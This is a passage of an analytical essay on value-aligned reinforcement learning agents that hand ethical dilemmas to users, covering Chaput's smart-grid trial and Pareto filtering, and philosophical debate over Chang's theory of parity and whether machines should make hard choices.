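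Chaput first tried to recognise dilemmas by comparing interests. An action was unsatisfactory if some other action had a higher interest on at least one value, and a situation was a dilemma if every action was unsatisfactory. In practice, any situation with more than one action on the Pareto front counted as a dilemma, and this included every situation in the first experiments.

Part of the trouble was that an action can escape dominance by leading by one millionth on a single value, as (0.900001, 0, 0, 0) does against (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The exploration profiles made this worse, since Chaput had designed them to find actions that excel in different ways. Having four values also gave a poor action four chances to come out ahead on one of them.

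This first definition was demanding, because the front contains a single action only when that action comes top on all four values. The chapter doesn't calculate how rarely that would happen, but if the 45 actions had independent random scores, the one that came top on the first value would have a 1 in 45 chance of coming top on each of the other three. The chance of all three is 1 in 45³, or 1 in 91,125, so a run of 10,000 steps would probably not contain one such situation.

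The revised definition uses ethical thresholds. The user states a minimum share ζᵢ of the theoretical interest for each value, and an action is acceptable if

Qᵢ / Qᵢ(theoretical) ≥ ζᵢ for every value i.

A situation is a dilemma if no action is acceptable. With thresholds of (0.8, 0.75), an acceptable action must reach at least 80% on the first value and 75% on the second. Chaput and colleagues also allow alternative thresholds, such as at least 60% on both ecology and well-being, or 80% on ecology but only 50% on well-being.

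This changes what "dilemma" means. Suppose one action reaches (0.7, 0.7) and dominates all the others. The values don't conflict, because the same action is best for both, but with thresholds of 0.8 the situation is a dilemma. Now take the three actions from the start of this section and set both thresholds at 0.4. The values conflict sharply, but (0.5, 0.5) meets both thresholds, so the situation isn't a dilemma and the agent acts without asking. Under this definition, a dilemma occurs when no action meets the user's thresholds, which can result from a conflict of values, poor learning or a situation in which nothing good is possible.

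### Asking once and remembering the answer

Before asking a person, the agent removes near-duplicates from the Pareto front. If two actions differ by less than 3% on each of their six settings, it keeps only one. There is little point in asking someone to choose between consuming 600 and 590 watt-hours.

The user then sees charts of the remaining actions' settings and interests, and picks an action. The user also moves sliders to set a lower and an upper limit on each of the 11 numbers that describe the situation. Chaput calls this set of limits a context. Whenever a later dilemma falls within all these limits, the agent repeats the chosen action without asking.

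Chaput had hoped to group similar dilemmas automatically. Each exploration profile sorts situations into a limited number of states, so one idea was to treat two dilemmas as the same if each of the five profiles put them in the same state. That still left 1,826 groups in 10,000 steps, and more than half of them occurred only once. A clustering algorithm also failed, because dilemmas arrived in scattered order and it kept creating new groups. Chaput concluded that the boundaries between groups depend on the person. A minute's difference at two in the morning is unlikely to matter to anyone, but a fall in comfort from 50% to 49% might matter to some users.

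When users draw the boxes, two dilemmas in the same box can have different fronts, unlike dilemmas that share the same states. Suppose the user prefers an action scoring (0.7, 0.4) to one scoring (0.4, 0.7) in the early evening, and draws a box that runs until morning. By midnight the chosen action might score (0.5, 0.3) and the other (0.6, 0.6). The published procedure doesn't check for dominance again before repeating a remembered choice, so the agent would take an action that is now worse on both values. A designer could fix this by having the agent ask again whenever the remembered action is no longer on the front.

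### The smart-grid trial

Chaput and colleagues first tested whether training had produced a useful range of actions. They drew 20 random sets of weights and used each to choose among the learned actions for 10,000 steps. Every set achieved a near-perfect average reward on at least one value, but often at the expense of another. One set had high scores of about 0.8 on well-being and affordability but the lowest score on equity, about 0.4. All 20 scored only around 0.2 on environmental sustainability.

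The group also computed the hypervolume, the share of all possible score combinations that at least one policy matches or beats. It was 0.103, which they call low. The environmental value alone explains much of this, because if no policy scores much above 0.2 on one value, the hypervolume can't be much above 0.2, however good the other scores are.

In the main trial, one of the authors played the user for 10,000 steps and answered 42 questions, most of them in the first 50 steps. The first question concerned an unrealistic starting situation, and its box never applied again, but the next two boxes covered roughly 400 and 800 dilemmas. At each step, discarding dominated options reduced the 45 options to 5 to 28, with a mean of 16. Removing near-duplicates then left 2 to 7, with a mean of 4.

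Four options is a manageable number, and 42 questions is far fewer than 10,000. But the number of questions depends heavily on how large the user makes the boxes. Someone who drew a single box around every possible situation would answer only one question. The number of questions matters less than whether the user would have picked the remembered action on a fresh look, which the trial didn't measure. Chaput designed simulated users who could have helped test this. One was a "flexible ecologist" who maximises sustainability as long as comfort stays above a certain level, and another favoured affordability by day and comfort by night. The chapter gives no results for them.

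The thesis chapter also records that all 10,000 steps of the trial were dilemmas, so the revised definition flagged as many situations as the one it replaced. Chaput suggests that the thresholds were too high and regards the trial as a worst case, since lower thresholds would have led to fewer questions. That is fair about the number of questions, but the agent never found an acceptable action, so the trial didn't test whether it could separate easy situations from hard ones. The weak environmental learning may have been partly to blame, because if an agent has barely learned to serve a value, a user who asks for a decent score on it will find every option unacceptable.

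### How much work dominance does

Neither the chapter nor the published paper compares the mean of 16 options with what chance would produce. The comparison is easy to make. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, study random points whose scores are independent, and give an exact integral for the probability that a point is undominated. For 45 options and four objectives, the expected size of the front works out as

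(p₁³ + 3p₁p₂ + 2p₃) / 6, where pₖ = 1 + 1/2ᵏ + 1/3ᵏ + … + 1/45ᵏ.

The three sums are about 4.395, 1.623 and 1.202, which gives an expected front of 18.1 options. So if the agent had filled its table with random numbers, dominance would have removed about 27 of the 45 options, compared with the 29 it removed in the trial.

The filter still has some use, because the 29 actions it removed were each worse than some alternative on the learned scores. But a table of independent random scores would have removed 27, so the reduction to 16 isn't evidence that the agent had learned anything. The final list was short mainly because near-duplicates were also removed. The dominance filter left about a third of the options, and removing near-duplicates left only a quarter of those. Real scores aren't independent. The front is shorter when values rise and fall together, and longer when they conflict or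 when each profile is trained to favour a different value.

The same calculation can be repeated for other numbers of objectives:

| Objectives | Expected front from 45 random options |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 18.1 |
| 6 | 32.2 |
| 8 | 40.2 |
| 10 | 43.5 |

Chaput thinks four values is already a lot, and wonders how the method would cope with six, eight or ten. On these figures, discarding dominated options would remove about 13 of 45 options with six values, and one or two with ten. Adding options has less effect than adding values. Doubling the number of options from 45 to 90 raises the expected number of undominated options from 18 to 26, whereas doubling the number of values from four to eight raises it to 40.

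Ilienko and Jin prove a fairly sharp limit on dominance filters. As the number of options n grows, a filter typically removes nothing once the number of objectives is well above 2 log₂ n, which is about 11 for 45 options. A system with dozens of moral values, which Chaput's algorithm allows in principle, would therefore have to rely on thresholds and near-duplicates to keep its questions short, unless the values were strongly correlated.

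### Trade-offs that the user doesn't see

Chaput aims to make trade-offs explicit and leave them to the user. The method does this for the dilemmas it presents, but it settles other trade-offs before the user sees anything.

A user who sets thresholds is ranking the options in advance, much as a user who sets weights would. With the three opening actions and a theoretical maximum of 1 on each value, thresholds of (0.4, 0.4) select the balanced action, (0.9, 0) selects the one that serves only the first value, and (0, 0.9) selects the one that serves only the second. The agent asks a question only if the user demands more than any action can give, for example with (0.6, 0.6).

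Thresholds can also imply rates of exchange that few users would intend. With thresholds of (0.8, 0.75), an action that scores (0.8, 0.75) passes and one that scores (0.79, 1) fails, as if 0.01 of the first value were worth more than 0.25 of the second. Allowing alternative thresholds helps, but only because the user then states the exchange openly. Someone who accepts either 60% on both values or 80% on ecology with 50% on well-being has said that 20 more points on ecology can make up for 10 fewer on well-being.

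Chaput's best argument for thresholds is that setting them wrongly is less dangerous than setting weights wrongly. Wrong weights lead to wrong actions that the user may never notice, while thresholds set too high lead to too many questions but don't make the agent act against the user's wishes. Chaput therefore advises people to err on the high side. This is sensible, but it can weaken the other safeguard, because a user who is tired of questions can stop them by drawing very large boxes. The agent will then act on choices made for quite different situations.

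If the thresholds are too low, the agent makes the choice itself. In the thesis chapter, when several actions are acceptable, the agent takes the one with the largest sum of interests, which is a weighted sum with equal weights. Suppose both thresholds are 0.5 and the acceptable actions score (0.95, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.7). The agent takes the first, because 1.45 is more than 1.4, and a user who would have preferred the balanced action never learns that it was available. The agent could ask whenever several acceptable actions are on the front, but it would then ask at nearly every step, which the thresholds were meant to prevent.

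Weights also influence which actions reach the user. During training, the profile with equal weights accepts any small change that raises the total, such as one that adds 0.05 to one value and takes 0.04 from another. A long series of these changes can turn a balanced action into an extreme one. The split dose in the drug example was undominated, but no set of weights would choose it. Training is likely to eliminate such actions before the agent applies the dominance test. Chaput acknowledges that there may be gaps between the profiles and suggests replacing them with a curiosity-driven search of unexplored regions.

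Finally, the interests on the user's screen depend on what the agent does next. In the update rule, Q′ₖ belongs to the action that the profile's weights would favour, so the interests that the well-being profile learns are accurate only if the agent keeps favouring well-being. If the user picks one of that profile's actions now and a greener one an hour later, the forecast behind the first choice was wrong. In *Apprentissage de décisions alignées sur des valeurs humaines*, a talk on the project, Chaput (2025) raised this as an open problem, because a planned sequence of actions is optimal only if the agent follows the rest of the plan, and it is unclear how to plan for a user who may change any step.

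One solution is to compare whole policies instead of single actions, as Deschamps and colleagues do when they define dominance. Each policy's scores then describe something the agent would actually do from start to finish. But Deschamps and colleagues warn that the Pareto front can be too large to compute, and that users can't easily visualise it when there are more than three objectives.

Their review also gives an example in which repeating a remembered choice can fail because the best action depends on earlier ones. A delivery truck serves two clients, and its owner wants to do as well as possible by whichever client it has served less. If the truck always acts the same way in the same situation, it keeps delivering to one client and neglects the other. Taking past deliveries into account lets it alternate. Chaput's agent repeats one action throughout a context, so it would also neglect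 one client unless the numbers describing its situation included a record of past deliveries.

### Can a dominated option be the right one?

Most of these problems concern the options that remain after the dominated ones are discarded. Discarding dominated options seems safer, but dominance is a good reason to do so only if the objectives cover everything that matters and the scores are right.

Suppose one way of heating a flat scores 0.80 on each of Chaput's four values and another scores 0.79 on each. The first buys power from the national grid and the second uses the building's own battery. A user who likes being self-sufficient might prefer the second, but self-sufficiency isn't one of the four values, so the agent discards it.

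Chaput partly recognises this in the thesis chapter, which does not treat two actions as duplicates merely because they have similar interests. Chaput argues that actions with different settings differ in nature and that the user should decide between them. If both heating plans scored exactly 0.80, the user would see both. It is odd that a difference of one hundredth is enough to hide one. If the four values capture what the user cares about, there is no need to show both plans when they tie. If they don't, a narrow defeat isn't a good enough reason to discard one. Adding self-sufficiency as a fifth value would solve this case, but each extra value lengthens the front.

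The agent could instead ignore small differences, which would also deal with the action that wins by a millionth. This is harder than it sounds. Suppose a designer marks options out of 100 on three objectives and ignores any difference of less than 10 marks:

| Option | First objective | Second objective | Third objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59 | 59 | 32 |
| B | 41 | 68 | 41 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 |

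A beats B by 18 marks on the first objective and trails by only 9 on each of the others, so A now dominates B. Likewise, B dominates C and C dominates A, so a filter that discarded every dominated option would discard all three. Rounding each mark to the nearest ten before comparing avoids such cycles, because every option then has a fixed position on each objective. But it makes the result depend on where the rounding boundaries fall, so 64 and 66 count as different while 66 and 74 count as equal.

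A more basic challenge arises even when moral views agree. The weak Pareto principle holds that if every view ranks one action above another, the combined ranking must too. Szabo and Modgil (2026) prove in *Accounting for Context* that a standard way of combining moral views can violate this principle when the weight on each view depends on the circumstances.

Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It can save either a stock of scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. The robot consults two moral views. Act utilitarianism judges each action by its consequences, and two-level utilitarianism follows rules where it has them and calculates consequences where it doesn't. Both rank the left room higher:

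| | Left room: insulin | Right room: patient |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 3 |

The robot starts with weights of 0.6 on act utilitarianism and 0.4 on the two-level view. But it has little computing power, so its forecasts of consequences are poor, and it multiplies the weight of any judgement that relies on them by 0.1. For the left room, both judgements rely on forecasts, so the weights are still 0.6 and 0.4 after rescaling to sum to one. The left room therefore scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2. For the right room, the two-level view uses a simple rule about saving lives, so only the weight on act utilitarianism shrinks. After rescaling, the weights are about 0.13 and 0.87, and the right room scores about 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61. The robot therefore saves the patient in the right room, although the insulin in the left room scored higher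 on both views.

Szabo and Modgil see this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups reverses when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six largest departments but a lower rate overall, because they applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. On this reading, the robot's choice isn't an error, and the weak Pareto principle is less secure than people assume.

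The reversal depends on using different weights for the two rooms. If the robot used any one set of weights for both, the left room would win by exactly one point. Different weights also make the result depend on where each view puts its zero. Suppose act utilitarianism scored the rooms 11 and 10 instead of 1 and 0. The left room would still score one point higher on that view, but the totals would be 8.2 for the left room and about 3.9 for the right, and the reversal would disappear. In the Berkeley case, an admission rate of zero means nobody got in. Moral theories have no obvious equivalent, so the comparison with Simpson's paradox is weaker than it looks.

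The robot does have good reason to doubt its figures for the insulin, but it could express that doubt in the scores. If the blockade may well end soon, the insulin is worth less than the forecast suggests, and with lower scores the left room might not dominate. The example therefore shows that a machine can be wrong about which options are dominated, not that a truly dominated option can be best. Chaput's agent would give the user no chance to notice such a mistake. A firefighter who knew how poor the robot's forecasts were might well choose the patient, but a filter run on the original scores would have offered only the insulin. Where scores are this unreliable, the agent should discard an action only if another action beats it by more than the likely error, or let the user look through what it has discarded.

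### Later work by the group

Chaput's talk reported a questionnaire on how usable the method is. Respondents read about the smart grid, set their own thresholds and worked through four invented situations. Asked whether the system should treat a situation as a dilemma and hand it over to them, respondents gave 75 favourable answers and 17 that were not. These figures count answers rather than people, so they don't show how many respondents wanted to be asked. One respondent didn't trust the machine to make an ethical evaluation, while another wanted it to decide without them because they had other things to do. Respondents found it hard to set numerical thresholds without a situation to consider, and some wanted to edit the proposed actions instead of choosing from a list. Chaput concluded that people should be able to decide, but that the system must also suit those who would rather not.

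The follow-up project, *Acceler AI*, keeps the idea that people and machines should learn from each other. It adds a transport case in which travellers in a large city choose how to get around, and their comfort conflicts with protecting the environment and limiting noise and pollution for residents.

The technical work has moved towards utility functions, which combine the objectives into one number but need not be weighted sums. *Thesis of Timon Deschamps*, a summary from the group's laboratory, LIRIS in Lyon, describes a method that adapts when a user's utility function changes by reusing what the agent learned for similar functions. Another method is for users who care about each individual outcome and won't accept a gain on one as compensation for a loss on another. Its representation grows with the square of the number of objectives, whereas some earlier techniques for such users needed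 representations that grew exponentially, so it could handle many more values than Chaput's four.

These methods could fix some weaknesses of the original agent, which can't learn after training and struggles as the number of values grows. But they need the utility function first. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) notes that in Deschamps's work on changing preferences, someone still has to supply the current function. Chaput's agent asked users to pick an action in a concrete situation, so they didn't have to specify a function. The thesis chapter suggests that an agent might one day derive a general rule from such choices. That would supply the missing function, provided that people's choices in dilemmas are consistent enough for a rule to fit them.

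## The case for keeping hard choices for people

A machine that learned a general rule from its user's answers could eventually stop asking the user. Ruth Chang, the chair of jurisprudence at Oxford, thinks such a rule would miss what people do when they make hard choices. On her account, someone whose options are on a par can create a new reason for themselves, and a machine cannot do this for them, even if it predicts their choice well.

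### The explanations that Chang rejects

*Hard Choices* describes a hard choice as one in which each option is better in some relevant respects and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. The chooser's reasons have in some sense "run out". Chang asks in what sense they have run out and rejects the usual answers.

One explanation for hard choices is that people don't know enough to tell which option is better. Chang's example of choosing between sorbet and apple pie counts against this, because people know what tastes better to them. She thinks the same is true of some serious choices. A patient offered a week of severe pain or a year of moderate headaches may judge that neither would hurt more and that they would not hurt equally.

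Nobody has that kind of authority over which career is better. Chang replies that people need only practical certainty, which requires more confidence when more is at stake. Being fairly sure is enough for someone wondering whether they turned off the kitchen lights, but not for someone wondering whether they left a baby in a parked car. By this standard, she argues, people can be certain enough that two careers are not equal and that neither is better. The argument is weaker for careers than for desserts, because careers matter more. Chang accepts that certainty is harder to reach in such cases, and extrapolates from clearer ones.

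Another answer is incommensurability, by which Chang means the lack of a common unit. But a choice can be easy even when its options share no common unit. No unit measures both a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement, yet anyone can tell which adds more to a good life.

Chang argues against incomparability, which she defines narrowly as the absence of any positive relation of value between options. She objects that people facing a hard choice sometimes rationally conclude that they have most reason to take one option. The philosopher Joseph Raz tried to explain how this could happen with incomparable options by suggesting that someone may choose a pear over a banana because they want the pear. Chang answers that if wanting the pear matters, it should have counted in the original comparison and made the pear better. If it doesn't matter there, bringing it in later changes the choice.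 She adds that people cannot use reason to choose between incomparable options, yet they seem to use it when choosing a career or a spouse.

In *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, Laitinen and Sahlgren retell another of her arguments. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, but Michelangelo is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad composer, so sculptors and composers can sometimes be compared. This shows that it makes sense to ask which of the two is more creative, but not that every such pair is comparable, just as Lisbon and Barcelona can both dominate a third weekend trip while neither dominates the other.

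### Parity and commitment

Chang's own explanation starts from the difference in value between two options. She asks whether the difference favours one of them and whether it has any size. Lemon sorbet differs from mud in a way that favours the sorbet. Two identical sorbets have a difference of zero. Between the sorbet and the apple pie, she thinks, there is a real difference in tastiness that favours neither, and this makes them on a par. Her classification, with the response she thinks fits each relation, looks like this:

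| How A and B relate | Does the difference favour one? | Is it more than zero? | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | Yes | Yes | Choose A |
| Equally good | No | No | Pick either |
| On a par | No | Yes | Commit to one or drift into one |
| Incomparable | No difference in value to assess | – | Select arbitrarily, outside the scope of reason |

Options are on a par, roughly, when they have very different qualities but are in the same neighbourhood of value overall. A teacher might give a B both to an original but poorly developed essay and to a well-written one that only repeats the class material. Chang concedes that one B essay may still be better than another, in which case the neighbourhood was too broad. She leaves open exactly how to draw neighbourhoods, and anyone who wants a machine to detect parity will have to decide this.

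Parity also creates a problem for dominance filters. Suppose a graduate compares law and philosophy on salary and intellectual interest. Law pays more, and the careers are on a par for interest. Law is then no worse in any respect and better in one, but according to *Hard Choices* it does not follow that law is better overall. A machine that gave both careers 7 out of 10 for interest would treat them as tied on interest and discard philosophy. If Chang is right, discarding dominated options is safe only where each objective behaves like a quantity.

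To explain how people choose between options that are on a par, Chang distinguishes two kinds of reasons. Given reasons come from outside the will, for example from facts about the options, while will-based reasons come from the chooser. When the given reasons are on a par, the graduate can put their will behind the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and may then have most reason to become a philosopher. Someone else in the same position could commit to financial security and have most reason to become a lawyer, and neither would be making a mistake. Given reasons limit this power, so nobody can create a reason to commit murder by willing it.

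Such a commitment differs from a promise because nobody else has to accept it, and the person can withdraw it a moment later. They can instead decline to commit and drift into law because it is safe or would please their parents. Chang counts drifting as rational because it doesn't go against any of the given reasons.

Commitment offers some protection against the money pump. A traveller who swaps Lisbon for Barcelona because they are committed to Gaudí's buildings has a reason to refuse the trader's next offer, an overpriced Lisbon weekend. A traveller who drifted to Barcelona without such a commitment, or whose commitment has lapsed, lacks that reason and still needs to remember what they gave up.

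It is less clear how a person can make something a reason by willing it to be one. The graduate already counted intellectual excitement when comparing the careers, so committing to it looks like counting it twice, which Chang criticizes Raz for doing. She answers that one fact can supply two reasons if they have different sources. Readers who doubt that the will is a source of reasons will still see this as double counting.

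### A machine with a fourth verdict

Chang (2021), in *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, applied this theory to machines. She argued that AI designers measure values in units, assume that one option must be better unless the two are equal, and treat values as already there to be found. She thought designers should ideally change this, but that if they couldn't, machines should work as enhanced calculators and make no decisions for people. Her objection to units applies to weighted sums but not to dominance filters.

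In her 2024 chapter *Human in the Loop!*, Chang accepts that machines already decide what news people read and who gets a mortgage, and asks how to make them safer. Designers already let people start or abort a machine's action, or set its weights. Chang proposes that a machine should also recognise hard choices, and then "halt its processing and await human input" (quoted in Wang).

*The Parity Model*, the Oxford Faculty of Law's description of Chang's current project, uses recruitment as its main example. A rule-based system compares applicants on criteria that people have given it. Most systems would return only "better", "worse" or "equal", but this one could also find two applicants on a par and flag them to the hiring committee. The committee would decide which values matter most in that case, and its decision would affect both the appointment and how the algorithm behaves later. The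 team is also making a prototype app that uses a language model to help individuals with hard choices. It would identify whether a choice is hard, take the user through the values at stake and ask what they might commit to.

A Systemic AI Safety grant from UKRI, the British research funder, pays for the project. The UK's AI Security Institute lists it under Chang and the roboticist Nick Hawes. It is one of 20 projects with seed grants of up to £200,000, according to *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, published by Oxford's Department of Engineering Science. The faculty describes it as a one-year project using simplified "toy" models. As of December 2026, the team does not appear to have published a design or any test results, so there is no evidence yet that the system can tell parity from a tie.

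The public descriptions also do not explain how far a commitment should carry over to later choices. Suppose the committee prefers an original applicant to a reliable one because it commits to originality. If the algorithm then favours originality in every later round, it turns one commitment into a standing policy. But on Chang's theory a commitment can lapse at any moment, so the algorithm would have to check that the committee still held it. Chaput's agent has a similar problem when it repeats a remembered choice. Checking every time would fit the theory better but lose much of the benefit of automation.

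Chang has also asked for a larger change in design. In a February 2025 lecture, summarised in Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, she criticised the use of measurable proxies for values. For example, a hiring algorithm that looks for CVs like those of current staff may mark people down for belonging to a different demographic group. She would prefer small, specialised systems that process facts about value directly. It is hard to see how a program could do this without some measurable proxy. Laitinen and Sahlgren more modestly conclude that training data must include people's evaluations, because differences in value often don't match measurable differences. A first car may transform someone's life, for instance, while a tenth hardly matters.

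### Is it wrong to flip a coin?

Chang denies that a machine may pick at random between options on a par. If it could, it would not need to halt. She holds that a coin flip is always intrinsically permissible under uncertainty, incomparability or indeterminacy, but never under parity. "Intrinsically" means based on how the options relate to each other, leaving aside matters such as saving time. She compares choosing under uncertainty to choosing between two black boxes. Incomparable options lie outside the scope of rational choice, so a random selection between them isn't irrational. If a vague concept makes it indeterminate what to do, the chooser may sharpen the concept either way.

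The claim about uncertainty is too broad. If the evidence makes one of two treatments 80% likely to be better, a doctor who flips a coin is making a mistake. The black boxes fit only cases where the evidence is evenly balanced and the chooser can't reasonably get more.

Choosing randomly between incomparable options can go wrong over a series of choices. Each random choice might be permissible by itself, but a traveller who flips a coin at each of the trader's offers can still fall into the money pump.

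Vagueness does not obviously make a coin flip acceptable either. Suppose it is vague whether Sartre's student should stay with his mother. Leaving her would be a grave wrong on some acceptable ways of making "better" precise, and staying would be a grave wrong on others. Flipping a coin seems as careless here as it would if the options were on a par.

When options are on a par, people's reluctance to flip a coin seems to depend partly on the stakes. Wang accepts a coin flip between Lisbon and Barcelona but expects Chang to find something wrong with it. Chang applied the theory of parity to chocolate pudding and strawberry ice cream in a February 2026 interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, and few people would mind a coin flip between those. High stakes alone don't explain the reluctance, because a coin flip seems fair when two patients have identical needs and there is only one dose of a drug.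 Leaving a serious choice to chance seems wrong when the options differ in ways that matter. That supports Chang's distinction between parity and equality, but it doesn't separate parity from vagueness or incomparability, where the options may differ just as much.

A further difficulty is that Chang considers it rational to drift into law because it is the easiest path, but irrational to choose it by flipping a coin. She could say that someone who flips a coin treats the careers as interchangeable, while someone who drifts only fails to take a stand, but this is a difference in attitude. If a machine has no attitudes, picking at random and following a default differ only in mechanism, so any objection to the machine flipping a coin has to be based on what its user loses.

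### Goodman's hard limit

In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) argues from parity that machines cannot resolve hard choices and should not try. Machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces the good and bad aspects of an outcome to one number. Any two numbers are either equal or one is greater, but when two options are on a par, neither is better and they are not equally good, so no such function can represent them. Goodman infers that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was wrong to speak of solving intelligence and then using it "to solve everything else".

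The argument works against a single score, and Abel and colleagues reached much the same result from the completeness axiom. But it doesn't establish a limit on machines in general, because ordinary computers can run dominance filters and sets of utility functions, both of which leave some options unranked. A machine with a single score can also pick one of two options on a par, even though the score misrepresents how they relate.

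Goodman also criticises the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should begin uncertain about what people value and learn it from their choices. Suppose Alice picks apple pie over lemon sorbet, and tastiness is all that matters to her. On the standard model, the machine can infer that she finds the pie at least as tasty, and that she would also choose pie with whipped cream over the sorbet. If the desserts may be on a par, neither inference is safe. What Alice values may also depend on a commitment she has yet to make. The problem with the inferences is real, but it doesn't depend on parity, because vagueness would block them too.

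Goodman's main example is fairness in hiring. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of a fair algorithm, and he cites a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that three basic conditions generally conflict. For example, suppose 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men who apply are suited to a job, and the algorithm can't tell applicants of the same sex apart. If it scores each woman 0.6 and each man 0.4, the scores match the true rates, but suited men score lower than suited women. If it scores everyone 0.5, suited men and women score the same, but the scores are too low for women and too high for men.

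Goodman concludes that some definitions of fairness are on a par and that only people can commit to one. The conflict between definitions shows that none satisfies every condition, which is like finding several options on a Pareto front. One definition might still be better overall for a particular job, so showing that they are on a par requires a separate argument.

His moral argument has a similar gap. To show the harm of drifting, he cites Hannah Arendt on people who went along with Nazi crimes without conviction. But refusing to take part was clearly better than taking part, so they did not face options on a par. The example shows only that drifting into a plainly worse option can be monstrous, and doing so is already wrong under Chang's theory.

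### Why a robot can't commit

Laitinen and Sahlgren agree with Goodman that machines can't make commitments, but for a different reason. Competent adults have normative powers, meaning they can create duties and reasons by promising, signing contracts or adopting policies for themselves. A robot may end up doing one thing rather than another, but it has no will of the kind that people should respect, so its selection doesn't create a reason.

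The robot's designers might try to commit on its behalf by programming it always to choose P over R, two options that are on a par. The robot then wouldn't recognise the choice as hard, because its settings rank P higher. Their commitment also may not settle whether P beats a slightly better version of R. Laitinen and Sahlgren also doubt that designers have the right standing to make this commitment. Someone who builds a faulty voting machine has power over the result of an election, but is not casting the citizens' votes.

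Settings that the user chooses in advance run into new hard cases in the same way. A delivery robot could phone its user each time, but that would make it less autonomous. The problem seems less severe than Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest. People already write wills and leave instructions for trustees, and we generally accept that these express their wishes even though new situations may arise. Such instructions work best when they specify what the person cares about and when to ask again.

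Laitinen and Sahlgren also think that parity would take a lot of computation. Plain pie and pie with cream are both on a par with sorbet, but not with each other. Since parity isn't transitive, they expect training data to need a label for each pair of options instead of a score for each option, which would mean 4,950 pairs for 100 job applicants. They believe rival theories avoid this problem, but vagueness has it too, because "neither definitely better nor definitely worse" isn't transitive either. A designer could also represent either parity or vagueness with a range of weights and calculate how each pair compares from individual scores.

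At the end of their paper, they consider letting the robot treat both options as good enough and choose between them by flipping a coin. They say only that this deserves a closer look. If choosing this way is acceptable, the robot's inability to commit does not matter much.

### Vagueness and hidden rankings

Broome's rival account needs no fourth relation. It includes a zone where neither option is definitely better. In an example that Laitinen and Sahlgren repeat, this zone contains churches that are neither definitely more nor definitely less impressive than Stonehenge.

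Broome's 1997 paper, *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?*, argues that this leaves no room for anything like parity. Suppose that, for some churches, it is simply false that the church is more impressive than Stonehenge and simply false that Stonehenge is more impressive than the church. This group of churches presumably has blurred edges, so for a slightly grander church it will be false that Stonehenge is more impressive but indeterminate whether the church is. Broome thinks this is impossible because, if one of these claims is false and the other is not, the other must be true. The group therefore can't have blurred edges unless it is vague all the way through.

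A defender of parity can reply that Broome's principle assumes what is in dispute. If parity is possible, ruling out that Stonehenge is more impressive than the church leaves open whether the church is more impressive or the two are on a par, and it may be vague which of these is true.

In *Hard Choices*, Chang's main objections to explaining hard choices by vagueness are that a fact about words is the wrong kind of thing to make a career choice hard, and that if the matter were indeterminate, people could settle it any way they liked. The second objection depends on her claim about coin flips, which looked doubtful in the student's case. Neither side has a decisive argument.

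According to epistemicism, hard choices are hard because people don't know how the options really rank. Wang names Paul Forrester as a defender and calls it a minority position, without arguing against it. Epistemicists can answer the sorbet example better than Chang allows. Comparing two pies is easier than comparing pie with sorbet, so an eater might notice that cream improves the pie and still be unable to tell whether the pie or the sorbet is tastier. Chang's requirement that the improvement be noticeable deals with errors in comparing the two pies, but the margin of error between pie and sorbet may be much wider. However, epistemicists must deny that people have full authority over what tastes better to them, which is a real weakness of the view.

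The rival accounts also give reasons to consult people. If there is a hidden ranking, a person's answer is evidence about it, although a machine with better evidence might judge more accurately. If the comparison is vague, someone has to make it precise, and it matters who has that authority. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that mathematics alone can't resolve the vagueness in debates about AI safety. They want developers to create channels for the people affected to respond. The case for human decisions can therefore survive without parity, but it loses Chang's idea that committing to an option adds a reason in its favour.

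### What people lose when a machine chooses

Wang objects that Chang and Goodman don't specify which kind of AI they mean. Neither discusses language models, which can call a choice hard and explain why. They also don't say what goes wrong when machines fail to recognise hard choices, although people have long accepted this failure in ordinary software. Wang adds that a theory of reasons is a poor standard for machines, which don't respond to reasons. A self-driving car may reliably put a pedestrian's safety ahead of an earlier arrival, but its algorithm has only ranked one option above another.

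The Parity Model partly answers the complaint about technology, since it names a rule-based recruitment system and an app built on a language model. The point about reasons also seems less damaging than Wang thinks. Chang's machine has to recognise when its user's reasons don't settle the choice, and it doesn't need reasons of its own to do that.

Cherwell's interviewer suggested to Chang that a machine would err only in hard cases. She replied by describing well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. Their choices need not be bad, but the child becomes the person the parents wanted. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, makes the same point about someone deciding between music and accountancy. It would be easy to write an algorithm that picked one, but by using it the person would give up the power to shape their own identity.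 On this view, better prediction doesn't help. Cheng reports Chang's claim that a machine can predict what someone would commit to, but that its values and theirs will drift apart unless the person actually commits.

People who let a machine settle a hard choice lose some agency, even if the outcome is no worse. This argument is persuasive for choices about careers and children but much less so for running a building's battery, although Chang's theory extends in principle to choices as small as hairstyles and toasters. Every step of Chaput's smart-grid trial counted as a dilemma, and it is hard to believe that residents would become more fully themselves by deciding each one.

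Even for careers, Chang's theory allows for delegation. Someone who asks a machine to choose between law and philosophy is drifting, which Chang thinks is rational, though she told Cherwell it "would be a shame". Her argument therefore supports giving people the chance to commit, but not requiring them to take it. A career app that showed only the top-ranked job would remove that chance, while an app that showed both jobs would preserve it, even if it let the user reply "you decide".

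## The case for letting machines settle some trade-offs

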